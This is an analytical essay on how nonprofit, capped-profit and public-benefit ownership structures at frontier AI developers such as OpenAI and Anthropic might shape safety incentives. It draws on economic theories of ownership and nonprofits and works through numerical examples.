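# Nonprofit, capped-profit and public-benefit ownership of frontier AI developers

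## Ownership between the private firm and the state

Most frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are ordinary businesses or divisions of them, run for their stockholders' profit. Two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a different form. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganised it as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025, according to its *Our structure*. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the subsidiary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a PBC, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects most of its directors.

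Both companies present these arrangements as a way to keep a business subordinate to a public mission. Investors fund frontier AI and want a return, and a company that answers only to them may skimp on safety when it is expensive. The mixed forms are meant to let a developer raise private money while giving final authority to someone who does not profit from cutting corners. They could instead reduce a company's commercial drive and add a safeguard too weak to matter. Which outcome is more likely depends on what owning a firm consists of.

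### The two rights of an owner

A bakery owner has contracts with a landlord, a flour mill, three employees and a bank. She holds the residual claim, the right to whatever money is left after all contractual payments, and in a bad year she gets nothing. She also decides whatever her contracts and the law leave open, such as whether the shop opens on Sundays or whether to switch to a cheaper flour that customers may not notice for months. This right is called residual control.

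In most firms the two rights go together, and LibreTexts' *Who Owns a Firm*, an economics textbook, treats the pair as the basis of ownership. Economists who study incomplete contracts emphasize control. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) argue that because listing every specific right over an asset in a contract is costly, one party may do better to buy all the rights that the contract does not list. They define ownership as the purchase of these remaining rights. The other party loses the same rights and so has less reason to put effort into the venture. Hart gives the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. The two can sign a contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years, but it will matter who owns the mine when something happens that neither side foresaw.

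Foss and Foss (1999), in *Understanding Ownership*, object to equating ownership with residual control alone. Identifying the residual claimant is also difficult. Kim argues in *Dynamic Corporate Residual Claimants* that corporate law gives stockholders votes and legal protection because they receive the profits, but that receiving profits is only one of several possible tests of who the residual claimant is. Another is who bears the risk of loss. By that test, the general public has some standing in a company whose product could injure people who never bought it, even though the public holds no shares or votes.

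### Why a private owner may cut too much

The standard argument about ownership and quality comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), which examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor, and applies the answer to prisons. The government can write a contract for a basic service, but some of what it wants is noncontractible quality, meaning a feature of a product or of conduct, such as care over safety, that nobody can specify and enforce in a contract. For example, a warden who hires fewer or cheaper guards may lower safety without breaching the contract.

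In their model a manager can put effort into two things. Effort *e* cuts costs by *c(e)* but lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)* to society. Effort *i* improves quality, for a gain of *β(i)* after its extra running costs. The manager and the government can both observe these efforts but cannot prove them to a court, so no contract can reward or forbid them. The manager's incentives therefore depend on who has residual control over the prison.

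A private contractor has that control and can cut costs without permission. He keeps all the savings while the public bears all the damage, so he keeps cutting until *c′(e)* = 1, where one more unit of effort saves only what it costs him. The right stopping point for society comes sooner, at *c′(e)* − *b′(e)* = 1, because the damage also counts. The government pays extra for a better prison only if it agrees to a new price, and in the model the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor gets only half the value of an improvement, so he improves the prison less than he should.

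A public manager needs the government's approval both to cut costs and to improve quality. When she proposes a cost cut, the two sides therefore divide the saving minus the damage to quality. She receives at most half of this net gain, and less if the government could carry out her idea with somebody else. Hart and colleagues write her share as *λ*/2, where *λ* runs from 0 (the government can fully replace her) to 1 (it cannot replace her at all). As a result, she cuts costs too little. She also improves quality less than the contractor does, unless she is irreplaceable, in which case she improves it as much.

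Private and public ownership can produce similar results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the saving is 4√*e*, the damage is *e*/2 and the gain from improvements is 4√*i*. The best possible outcome is then worth about 6.7 to society after the cost of effort. The private contractor produces 5.0, an irreplaceable public manager 5.2, and a public manager with *λ* = ½ only 3.2. The public manager's restraint in cutting costs benefits society, but when *λ* = ½ the loss from her lack of drive is larger than that benefit.

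In the general case, costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower. Private ownership is better when cost-cutting barely reduces quality, or when there is little to cut and public managers have weak incentives. Public ownership is better when the harm to quality from cost-cutting nearly cancels the savings and either improvements matter little or public managers are about as keen to make them as private ones. Hart and colleagues assume for convenience that a cut never does more damage than it saves. Allowing the opposite case, which they say would be easy to analyse, would make the contractor's freedom to cut costs look worse.

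Competition can remove much of a private owner's incentive to cut quality. If customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, a supplier who cuts it gets a lower price, and in the extreme case he makes the choices that are best for society. Hart and colleagues found this argument plausible for schools but probably wrong for health care, where patients cannot easily tell good treatment from bad.

Public ownership also has weaknesses. The basic model assumes a government official who wants only what is good for society. A corrupt politician will instead sell off too much, because a buyer will pay a larger bribe for a private prison than a would-be warden will pay for an insecure job. A politician who wants the support of public employees will sell off too little. Researchers also disagree about why public managers lack drive. Hart and colleagues assume that the government can replace them more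 easily. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to their article, instead attributes the problem to the managers' lack of control rights, which leads to softer budget constraints (roughly, laxer limits on what they may spend). If the reply is right, taking control away from the people who run an organisation weakens their motivation even when they are irreplaceable.

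### Nonprofits and hybrids

Different people can hold the right to a firm's profits and the right to make its decisions. Suppose a baker retires, leaves the profits to her grandchildren and gives an old friend the right to make the decisions. Because the friend receives none of the money, he has no reason to buy cheaper flour, but he also has little reason to get up at four in the morning to bake.

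A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but the nondistribution constraint bars it from paying that surplus to those who control it, so nobody in charge has a residual claim. Its own board, rather than an official, has residual control, as in a private firm. But board members, like the officials who run a public agency, cannot pocket the savings from a cut in quality.

A hybrid here is a developer that can pay investors but whose control or legal duties are partly separated from the claim on profit. One kind is the capped-profit company, whose investors can receive returns only up to a fixed multiple of their investment. OpenAI took that form before it became a public benefit corporation.

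Hart and colleagues compared only private and public ownership, so applying their model to hybrids takes some interpretation. In the model, the only restraint on cost cutting is that a cut needs the consent of someone who cares about the damage. A trust or foundation that controls a company could play that role. Separating stockholders from managers could not, because, as Hart and colleagues point out, the two groups can still share the gains from a cut and ignore the harm to everyone else. A controlling trust or foundation also differs somewhat from the government in the model, which is directly affected by the damage and must approve each change. A trust has only a duty to care about the damage, and if its power is limited to choosing directors, it may never see the decision that causes it.

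"Private efficiency" here means the strong incentive to cut costs and innovate that people have when they both make the decisions and keep the proceeds, along with their ability to raise money by selling a share of those proceeds. "Public-style safety incentives" means the position of someone who has residual control, cannot pocket the savings from cutting safety, and has reason to weigh the harm to outsiders. The second term does not imply that governments are careful in practice, since a state with a military or commercial interest in AI might be as impatient as any investor.

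### Who owns the developers

Most frontier laboratories are closer to the private firm than to the state. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years trying to move away from the private end by negotiating for an independent legal structure inside Google, partly because its founders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and the laboratory, now Google DeepMind, remains part of Google.

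The forms as of December 2026 are these:

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who may receive profit | Limit on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group PBC), not listed, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints every director and can replace any of them | All stockholders in proportion to their shares, including the Foundation, Microsoft, staff and other investors | None since October 2025, but the Foundation may not pay its own share out to those who control it |
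| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' special share has 50.1% of the vote on the rest | Holders of Class A and Class N stock | None |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's stockholders elect Alphabet's board; its two founders hold about half the votes | Alphabet's stockholders | None |
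| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Stockholders | None |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | SpaceX's stockholders; Elon Musk holds most of the votes | SpaceX's stockholders | None |
| Safe Superintelligence (as of 2025) | Private for-profit company | Not public | Founders, staff and investors | None made public |

The OpenAI row is based on the company's own account and an agreement it signed with the state of California. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of the PBC so long as the Foundation holds a special class of stock. At the reorganisation, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. These stakes have probably changed since, because OpenAI raised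 $122 billion in March 2026 and about $11 billion more in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

The main source for Anthropic is its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), which calls the structure "novel". Neither the trust's share nor the founders' special share carries any right to profit, although the founders also own ordinary stock. The number of directors comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust's majority may be less secure than the table suggests, because on the commentator Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

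xAI, the company that Musk founded to build the Grok models, no longer has a separate set of owners. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, as JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) notes, and went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started with two partners in 2024, is the hardest to place. It has promised to build nothing but a safe superintelligence, which is a statement of purpose, and it has not made public any legal arrangement that would hold it to that purpose if its investors or managers changed their minds.

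Founders of ordinary companies can also have more control than their share of the profit would give them. Zuckerberg's votes far outweigh his stake in Meta, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces part of Anthropic's design to founders like him. But a founder with extra votes still grows richer when the stock rises, and so has a private owner's reason to cut costs. A hybrid differs only if the people who control it lack that reason. Anthropic's trustees come closest, since their share pays nothing. The OpenAI Foundation is a less clear case. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it loses money whenever caution lowers the company's value. Its directors cannot keep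 that money, so the case for the Foundation as a guardian of safety depends heavily on how much a ban on paying out profit changes their behaviour.

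## How a ban on paying out profit can protect quality

The nondistribution constraint bars the people who control a nonprofit from taking its surplus for themselves. Any improvement it makes in quality or safety comes from changing what those people can gain by cutting corners, since it sets no standard for either.

### Contract failure

Henry Hansmann, an American law professor, built the leading economic theory of nonprofits on this idea in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Competition protects buyers who can compare what sellers offer, agree clearly on a product and a price, and check afterwards that they got it. Hansmann called it contract failure when buyers cannot do these things. A seller who wants profit can then deliver less than promised and keep the difference, and switching sellers doesn't help much, because the next one has the same incentive. The people who control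 a nonprofit have the same opportunity to cheat, but they may not take the money home. Hansmann described the nonprofit's legal commitment to spend all its earnings on its services as a second, broader contract on top of the one with each buyer.

Relief aid is the clearest example. Someone who gives $50 to CARE, a charity that delivers food to people in poor countries, is in effect buying food for a stranger. She will never meet the family that eats it, and the family doesn't know what she paid for, so an ordinary company could deliver $20 worth of food without either of them finding out. Even if she watched the food arrive, she couldn't tell whether her $50 had bought more of it or only increased the company's profit. A nonprofit can't prove that her money bought more food either, but she knows that its directors can't legally pocket the difference.

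Hansmann called an organisation like CARE a donative nonprofit because most of its income comes from gifts and grants. A commercial nonprofit earns most of its income from fees. The two categories are ends of a scale, since the Salvation Army relies mainly on donations but also runs thrift stores, and hospitals rely mainly on fees but also seek gifts from rich donors.

Nursing homes were his main commercial example. Residents may be too frail to judge their care, complain about it or move, and an insurer, which has less stake in the quality, often pays the bill. He saw the same problem in hospitals and, to a lesser extent, in day care. He thought medicines were different, even though patients know little about them, because each purchase is small and a dissatisfied customer can easily change brands.

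Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that contract failure theory treats donors and customers alike. He accepted contract failure as part of the explanation for nonprofits that serve donors, but thought it confused the analysis of those that serve customers, which he saw as solving a different problem. According to Hwang and Lund (2025), *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, he thought that problem was control, and that customers get more say over a nonprofit than over a company. They find little support for this. The distinction between donors and customers is also less clear than Ellman suggests. A nursing home resident who can neither assess her care nor leave is hardly better protected than a donor to the charity CARE.

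### Why a founder would give up the profit

Contract failure explains why buyers might prefer a nonprofit, but not why anyone would start one, since the founder gives up the right to the profits of a business that might have made her rich. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, showed that even a completely selfish founder may do so. They did not think tax breaks were the main reason. John Muir founded the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, in 1892, long before the United States had its modern income tax. In 1994, 55% of American donors came from households with incomes below $40,000, which gain little from tax deductions.

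Hansmann stressed that buyers may not know the quality of what they are buying, but Glaeser and Shleifer stress that even buyers who do know may be unable to prove it. Parents may see that a school has replaced good teachers with cheap ones and still have no evidence to show a judge. The quality of the teaching is noncontractible, like the safety of the prisons in the previous section.

Suppose a woman is opening a nursery school. She first decides whether it will be a company or a nonprofit. She then promises parents a quality *q\**, sells a place and collects the fee. She hires teachers only after that, which determines the quality *q* that the child actually gets.

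The parents know that she may not keep her promise, so the fee depends on the quality they expect, written *q̂*:

*P = z − m(q\* − q̂)*

Here *z* is the fee parents would pay if they fully trusted the promise, and *m* is how much that fee falls for each unit by which they expect her to miss it. A high *m* means parents care a great deal about the part of quality that no contract can cover.

Running the school costs *c(q)*, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The founder also dislikes cheating. Each unit of quality below the promise costs her *b* in something other than money, which could be a guilty conscience or damage to her good name. If the school is a company, she ends up with

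*P − c(q) − b(q\* − q)*.

She collects the fee before she hires the teachers, so nothing she does afterwards will change it. For each unit by which she lowers quality, she saves *c′(q)* and loses *b*, so she keeps lowering it until *c′(q) = b*.

If the school is a nonprofit, she can't take the surplus as cash. She can only enjoy it as perquisites, meaning benefits that come with the job, such as shorter days, longer holidays, free meals or a nicer office. These are worth less to her than money, because with money she could have bought whatever she liked. Glaeser and Shleifer write the value she puts on one unit of surplus as *d*, a number below 1. Her total becomes

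*d[P − c(q)] − b(q\* − q)*.

She still loses *b* for each unit of quality she cheats on, but the money she saves is worth only *d* times as much to her as it would be to a company's owner. She therefore stops lowering quality where *d·c′(q) = b*, or *c′(q) = b/d*. Marginal cost is higher there than at the quality the company chooses, and because marginal cost rises with quality, the nonprofit provides higher quality.

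To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the cost is *c = q²/2*, so that *c′(q) = q*, and let *b* = 2, *d* = 0.5, *q\** = 5 and the fee be 40 − *m*(5 − *q*), where *q* is the quality that parents correctly expect. The company then delivers quality 2 and the nonprofit delivers 2/0.5 = 4. Both fall short of the promised 5, but the nonprofit comes much closer.

Whether the founder wants to run a nonprofit depends on *m*. Suppose *m* is 10. Parents expect quality 2 from a company and pay 10. Teaching costs 2, which leaves her 8 in cash, but she loses 6 because she dislikes cheating, so she ends up with 2. Parents expect quality 4 from a nonprofit and pay 30. Teaching costs 8, and the surplus of 22 is worth only 11 to her, but she loses only 2 from cheating, so she ends up with 9.

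| *m* | Company's fee | Founder's gain from a company | Nonprofit's fee | Founder's gain from a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 20 | 36 | 12 |
| 7.2 | 18.4 | 10.4 | 32.8 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 9 |

In general she gets 32 − 3*m* from the company and 14 − 0.5*m* from the nonprofit. The two are equal at *m* = 7.2, and above that she prefers the nonprofit. (The article's second proposition, as printed, has the direction the wrong way round. The proof in its appendix agrees with the result here.)

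Parents who choose the company expect quality 2 and pay for quality 2, so nobody is fooled. The temptation to cheat hurts the founder, who would happily promise quality 4 for a higher fee if parents could believe her. By making cheating less profitable for herself, she makes the promise believable. Glaeser and Shleifer call this a commitment to soft incentives.

The nonprofit becomes less attractive as the business becomes more profitable. If parents would pay 100 instead of 40 for a school they fully trusted, *m* would have to exceed 19.2 before the founder chose the nonprofit. The constraint costs her half of the surplus, so her loss grows with the surplus while the benefit of the commitment stays the same. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore expect few nonprofits in very profitable activities, whatever the quality problems there.

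A founder with a stronger conscience gives up less. If *b* rises from 2 to 2.5, the threshold in the example falls from 7.2 to 6.75. The model doesn't depend on altruism, since fear of a bad reputation would have the same effect. Under a technical condition on costs, though, it predicts that altruists will choose nonprofits more often. Buyers who can't tell whether a founder is altruistic may then take nonprofit status as a sign that she is.

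For the same reason, the theory is difficult to test. A company and a nonprofit may offer the same quality in everything a contract can specify and differ only in the rest. Statisticians will often be unable to measure quality that a court cannot verify, so Glaeser and Shleifer were not surprised that researchers comparing hospitals sometimes had trouble finding any difference.

### Donations, competition and conversion

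A donation to the company makes the owner richer but doesn't change quality, because the company's rule, *c′(q) = b*, doesn't depend on its income. For the nonprofit, Glaeser and Shleifer also assume that each further perquisite pleases the founder less than the one before. A donation increases the surplus, so the founder has less to gain from cheating to increase it further, and quality rises. A donor who wants a better school therefore has a reason to give to a nonprofit even without a contract or a tax deduction.

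Donors have less reason to give to a nonprofit that is already rich, because an extra gift hardly changes its founder's incentives. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest this is why some well-endowed nonprofits work hard to stay short of cash, for instance by spending only 5% of the endowment each year.

Buyers of most goods are protected in other ways. Diamond buyers rely on certificates from the Gemological Institute of America, a nonprofit, and makers of luxury cars protect their reputations because they want to sell more cars. Patients can change doctors or ask for a second opinion, which may be why doctors' practices are usually for-profit while many hospitals are nonprofit. In Glaeser and Shleifer's view, nonprofit status is usually necessary only when both the scope for cheating and the harm from it are very large. Their strongest example is donations, because a donor can't take the money back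 or switch to a competitor.

The protection also depends on the founder being unable to abandon nonprofit status later. Suppose that parents in the *m* = 10 case pay 30 for a place at the nonprofit school, and she then carries out a conversion, a change of legal form that removes or loosens a limit on paying out profit. As a company owner she now provides quality 2 and keeps 28 in cash, which is worth 22 to her after subtracting her dislike of cheating, instead of 9. Parents who expect this will pay only 10 from the start, and the advantage of being a nonprofit disappears. Glaeser and Shleifer nevertheless considered the commitment fairly credible in the United States, because hospitals that converted faced restrictions on how the new company could use its profits, though they acknowledged that some abuses occurred.

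### What the constraint does not do

If the founder has neither a conscience nor a reputation to lose, *b* is zero, so *b/d* is also zero and the nonprofit's quality is as bad as the company's. The constraint increases the effect of any concern the people in charge already have, but it can't create that concern. It also does little about motives other than money. A director who wants fame, or wants to run the largest organisation in the field, can sacrifice quality for these goals without paying herself anything.

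A founder who does want money can legally get some of it out. She can set herself a generous salary, rent the school a building she owns at a high price, or hire her brother's firm to cook the lunches. The rent and catering deals are related-party contracts, meaning contracts between an organisation and the people who run it or their families and businesses. The school records all these payments as costs, so they don't look like profit. In the model this raises *d*, because the founder can turn the surplus into something closer to cash. If *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, quality falls from 4 to 2.5, and parents who haven't noticed keep paying for a quality of 4.

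Few people can stop her. Hwang and Lund point out that a nonprofit has no shareholders to vote out bad managers. Its directors and officers owe it legal duties of care and loyalty, but hardly anyone has an incentive to enforce them. State attorneys general are the official monitors but generally lack the resources for close supervision, the federal tax authority mostly checks compliance with tax rules, and donors often don't monitor enough. Many nonprofit executives receive large salaries, but a high salary alone doesn't prove evasion of the ban, because a nonprofit hospital, for example, has to compete with companies for the same managers.

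Some nonprofits make perquisites less tempting by choosing who is in charge. Religious orders that restrict their members' consumption run many schools and hospitals, and nonprofit boards often include donors, who would rather their money go to the cause than to a larger office for the director. Glaeser and Shleifer treat both as ways to strengthen the constraint. In the example, lowering *d* to 0.4 is enough for the founder to deliver the full quality of 5.

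The constraint also weakens the incentive to avoid waste, since it reduces the reward for every kind of saving. Suppose the head of the nursery could save 100 by spending a tedious month renegotiating its insurance, with no effect on the children. If the nursery were a company she owned, she would keep the 100. At a nonprofit with *d* = 0.5 the saving is worth 50 to her, so she won't do it if she values her month at 60. The public manager in the prison model also has a weaker incentive to save.

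Hansmann expected nonprofits to use their resources less efficiently than companies and to expand more slowly when demand grew, partly because they have trouble raising capital. A nonprofit can borrow, save its surpluses or ask for gifts, but it can't sell shares, because a share is a claim on future profit. Borrowing is a poor substitute when a project is expensive and likely to fail. Lenders who get a fixed rate of interest gain nothing extra if the project does very well, and lose their money if it fails, so they will usually refuse where shareholders might take the chance. Hansmann concluded that the nonprofit form is worth these disadvantages only where contract failure is serious enough.

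*Agents Without Principals*, a later article in the *New York Law School Law Review*, questions whether buyers benefit even there. It argues that a nonprofit, with no shareholders demanding profits, can become inefficient or spend its customers' money on activities they would refuse to pay for if they could see them. These losses might cost customers more than the profits a company would have paid out. The article also notes that the ban doesn't help anyone choose between two nonprofits, since both are subject to it.

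Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, reached a milder conclusion, that nonprofits with such weak oversight often come to resemble cooperatives run for their workers' benefit. He found strong signs that elite workers had taken control in hospitals, museums, universities and the church. All four still carried out their basic missions reasonably well, and he thought competition was probably the reason. If so, a nonprofit with no serious competitor lacks an important check, and a ban on paying out profit won't replace it.

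### Nonprofits where buyers need no protection

Hwang and Lund show that many nonprofits survive in markets where buyers can judge quality for themselves, although these costs, if they are real, should have driven them out. A nonprofit foundation owns 99.9% of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, foundations own the furniture company IKEA, and a charitable trust holds most of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey. Customers can easily compare car parts, furniture and chocolate. Even universities fit the theory less well than they did in 1980, because applicants can now consult detailed rankings and advisers. Hwang and Lund conclude that contract failure explains only part of why nonprofit businesses exist.

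Hansmann came to a similar view of foundation-owned companies. In work with the economist Steen Thomsen, he acknowledged that the customers of such firms in Denmark don't need special reassurance. They suggest instead that a founder gives control to a foundation with a lasting purpose because he can't write a contract that will bind whoever runs the company after his death. They admit that this explains why founders set up such foundations but not why the companies go on doing well.

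Hwang and Lund answer that a sincere purpose can perform some of the functions of shareholders. It gives managers a goal, motivates employees who share it, and gives employees and customers a standard to hold the organisation to. They argue that people believe in a purpose more readily when the organisation gives something up for it, so a ban on paying out profit gives nonprofits an initial advantage. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, the sacrifice that lowers *d* would also help to attract and keep people with a high *b*.

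The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Hwang and Lund acknowledge that success, which they define to include product quality, working conditions and survival, is hard to measure, and that some of their evidence is anecdotal. Some of their examples were also established companies before a foundation took control. Mahle's founders already had a business when they created its foundation in the 1960s, so the company's later success may owe as much to what they had built as to foundation ownership.

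## Whether the theory fits AI developers

The nondistribution constraint helps people who pay for something whose quality they cannot enforce, such as parents paying for a nursery or donors to a charity. An AI developer's conduct also affects many people who have never paid it anything.

### Who has to trust the developer

Paying customers can protect themselves fairly well. A business that buys access to a model can run its own work through it, compare the answers with a rival's and switch suppliers next month. Hansmann thought that easy switching made nonprofits unnecessary for medicines. Hwang and Lund point out that several nonprofit drug makers operate today, so easy switching doesn't rule nonprofits out, but it does reduce the need for them. Customers still don't know whether the developer has tested for rare failures or quietly replaced the model with one that is cheaper to run. But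 a contract can forbid the replacement, and a failure that hurts many customers also loses the developer business.

Donors fit Hansmann's theory much better. OpenAI's first backers were in much the same position as donors to CARE, and the ban on paying out profit gave them some real assurance. But that assurance covers only donations, and a developer that raises billions from investors has few donors left.

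Employees also contribute, in a sense, if they accept a lower salary because they believe in the work. According to Hwang and Lund, OpenAI's mission helped it hire leading people away from better-paying companies such as Google and Facebook. Employees who make that sacrifice want to know that their work won't simply enrich an owner, and nonprofit control gives them a reason to believe it won't. They can also see from the inside whether the company is careful, and leave if it isn't.

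In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been candid with it. About 730 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and brought him back, and Microsoft offered them all jobs. The board agreed within days to reinstate him. Hwang and Lund think the staff protected the mission from a misguided board. They contrast this with Amazon in 2018, when more than 450 employees asked the company to stop selling facial-recognition software to the police and Amazon refused.

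Differences in scale and financial incentives weaken the comparison. The Amazon letter came from a tiny share of the workforce, while nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave, which would have worked at any company. OpenAI's employees could also receive equity in the for-profit subsidiary, so many of them stood to lose money if it collapsed. Their letter appealed to the mission, but signing it would have been in their financial interest even if they had not cared about the mission.

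Governments buy AI models too, but they have less need to rely on a supplier's legal form, because they can pass laws, demand documents and impose fines. However, they may act late or not at all. The economist Burton Weisbrod, whose theory Hwang and Lund mention alongside Hansmann's, proposed that nonprofits exist because governments provide less of some collective goods than part of the public wants, and citizens who want more pay for it privately. People who think governments do too little about AI risk could likewise pay for extra caution by funding a nonprofit developer. But such a developer would probably struggle to raise enough money, because everyone else would benefit without contributing.

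Bystanders have the least protection. Suppose a criminal uses a model to help write an attack on a hospital's computers, and patients who never used the model die. They had no fee to withhold, no contract to sue under and no shares to sell. A catastrophe could harm people in every country, most of them not customers of the developer responsible. Contract failure theory barely applies to them, because it concerns the parties to a bargain.

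Some hybrids avoid this difficulty because they do business with the people they want to help. Eldar, in *The Role of Social Enterprise and Hybrid Organizations*, argues that legal forms for hybrid firms have largely been ineffective, in large part because there is no theory of what makes some hybrids work better than others. He looks for one among organisations that have widened access to capital and improved employment. Hwang and Lund report that he defines a social enterprise as one that commits to trading with its beneficiaries, who either buy what it sells or supply what it uses. A lender to poor farmers finds out fairly soon whether they can repay. An AI developer has no similar dealings with the people who would suffer if it released a dangerous model.

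### When the harm falls on outsiders

The nursery school example can show how much this matters. Suppose a school that skimps on quality also skimps on hygiene, and so passes infections to neighbourhood families whose children don't go there. Parents care only a little about the missing quality, so the fee falls by *m* = 2 for each missing unit. The other families lose a further 8 per unit. Everything else is as before, so the founder still promises quality 5 and values a nonprofit's surplus at half its size.

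| | Company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality delivered | 2 | 4 |
| Fee | 34 | 38 |
| Founder's gain | 26 | 13 |
| Loss to other families | 24 | 8 |
| Founder's gain minus that loss | 2 | 5 |

Parents expect the quality they get and pay what it is worth to them, so they neither gain nor lose. The total benefit to everyone is 5 with the nonprofit and 2 with the company, but the founder chooses the company because it gives her 26 instead of 13. She would make the same choice even if the other families lost 80 per unit, since their loss doesn't affect her income.

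Each missing unit of quality does damage worth 10 in this example. In the earlier case with *m* = 10, parents bore all of that damage and paid the founder more for choosing the nonprofit. Outsiders pay nothing, so they can't reward her for that choice.

Two other things would change the result. One is a law that made the founder compensate the other families. She would then lose 10 for each unit she skimped on (8 in damages and 2 in conscience), while the last unit of quality costs only 5 to supply. She would deliver the full 5 units even as the owner of a company. But this works only as long as she can pay. An AI catastrophe could do more damage than the developer is worth, and its owners would pay nothing for the excess.

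The other is a founder who dislikes cheating more. If her dislike amounts to 4 per unit instead of 2, her company delivers quality 4. She still gains 26, the other families lose 8, and the total rises from 2 to 18. That is a much larger increase than she could achieve by choosing the nonprofit form with her original dislike of cheating. With these numbers, the character of the person in charge matters more than the legal form. But outsiders can't observe her character, and she may not stay in charge.

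### Purpose in place of shareholders

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit anyway. Hwang and Lund argue that a sincere purpose can serve some of the functions of shareholders, which suggests why such an organisation might do well.

The first function of a purpose is to give managers direction. The directors of an ordinary company are supposed to serve its stockholders, and they tend to drop other goals when those goals cost money. A nonprofit's directors owe a duty of obedience, which requires them to carry out its mission. Hwang and Lund give the example of Patagonia, a clothing company controlled by a nonprofit. Its managers are expanding its repair and second-hand business even though they know this will reduce sales of new clothes.

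Purpose can also motivate people. Some psychological research finds that pay tied to results can reduce people's own desire to do a job well, especially if outsiders set the targets. Hwang and Lund suggest that stock awards may therefore weaken the commitment they are supposed to encourage. They cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms that found that companies with a clear purpose had better accounting results and stock performance.

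A nonprofit can save money because it has no shareholders expecting dividends and can reinvest its whole surplus. But Hwang and Lund expect businesses that need a lot of capital to choose a mixed structure. They think a company can get some of the same benefits by putting its purpose first and using special classes of stock to stop shareholders from interfering. Their examples include OpenAI and Anthropic.

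This account plausibly explains why talented people might work hard for a hybrid, but it gives less reason to think that a hybrid will be careful. The study of 429 firms measured financial performance, not harm to outsiders, and since the firms were publicly traded, ordinary companies can get at least some of the benefits of purpose. Motivation can also work against caution. An engineer who believes that her laboratory must build powerful AI before a less responsible rival does may work harder and skip more tests than one who only wants a salary.

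Much then depends on who interprets the purpose. In 2023 OpenAI's directors and staff both appealed to the same mission, and one director told executives that letting the company fail might be consistent with it. Hwang and Lund acknowledge that staff enforcement can do harm as well as good. If the staff make the final decision, they may choose the interpretation that protects their jobs and the value of their shares.

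### Ownership by whoever cares most

*Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2001) addresses who should have final control, a question that neither contract failure nor purpose settles. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped produce it, and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. The absence of an AI catastrophe is a public good in this sense.

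The usual economic theory says that whoever makes the most important investment should be the owner, because owners get more of the return on their effort. Besley and Ghatak use the example of a school to reach a different conclusion. A government can spend 2 to improve the school. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to an education charity that cares a great deal about the children. The charity has money but doesn't know how to improve schools. The two sides can't write a contract about quality, so they bargain after the government has spent the money.

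Suppose the government owns the school. Once it has made the improvement, it will keep the school running, because that is worth 1 to it. The charity gets its benefit of 5 without paying, so it refuses to contribute. The government foresees that it would spend 2 and get back 1, so it doesn't invest.

If the charity owns the school instead, it can't complete the improvement without the government, so neither gets anything if they can't agree. They split the total value of 6 equally, with the charity paying the government enough to bring the government's share to 3. The government makes 1 after its costs, so it invests. Ownership by the party that cares more therefore leads the other party to invest.

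Their general model lets both sides invest. Let *θg* and *θn* be the value that the government and the charity put on each unit of benefit. Let *b* be the benefit if they work together and *B* the smaller benefit if they fall out and the owner continues alone. The government's payoff, after spending *yg*, is

*[(θg + θn)b + (θg − θn)B]/2 − yg*.

The charity's payoff has the same form, with the two values swapped in the second bracket and its own spending subtracted. Ownership affects only *B*. If the charity cares more, *θg − θn* is negative, so the government invests more when its effort adds less to *B*. Besley and Ghatak assume that some of the value of an investor's work depends on what she knows and is lost if the owner dismisses her, so the government's effort adds less to *B* when the charity is the owner. The charity's effort adds more to *B* when the charity is the owner, and the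 charity gains from a larger *B*. So if the charity cares more, both sides invest more under its ownership, whichever of them has the more important skills.

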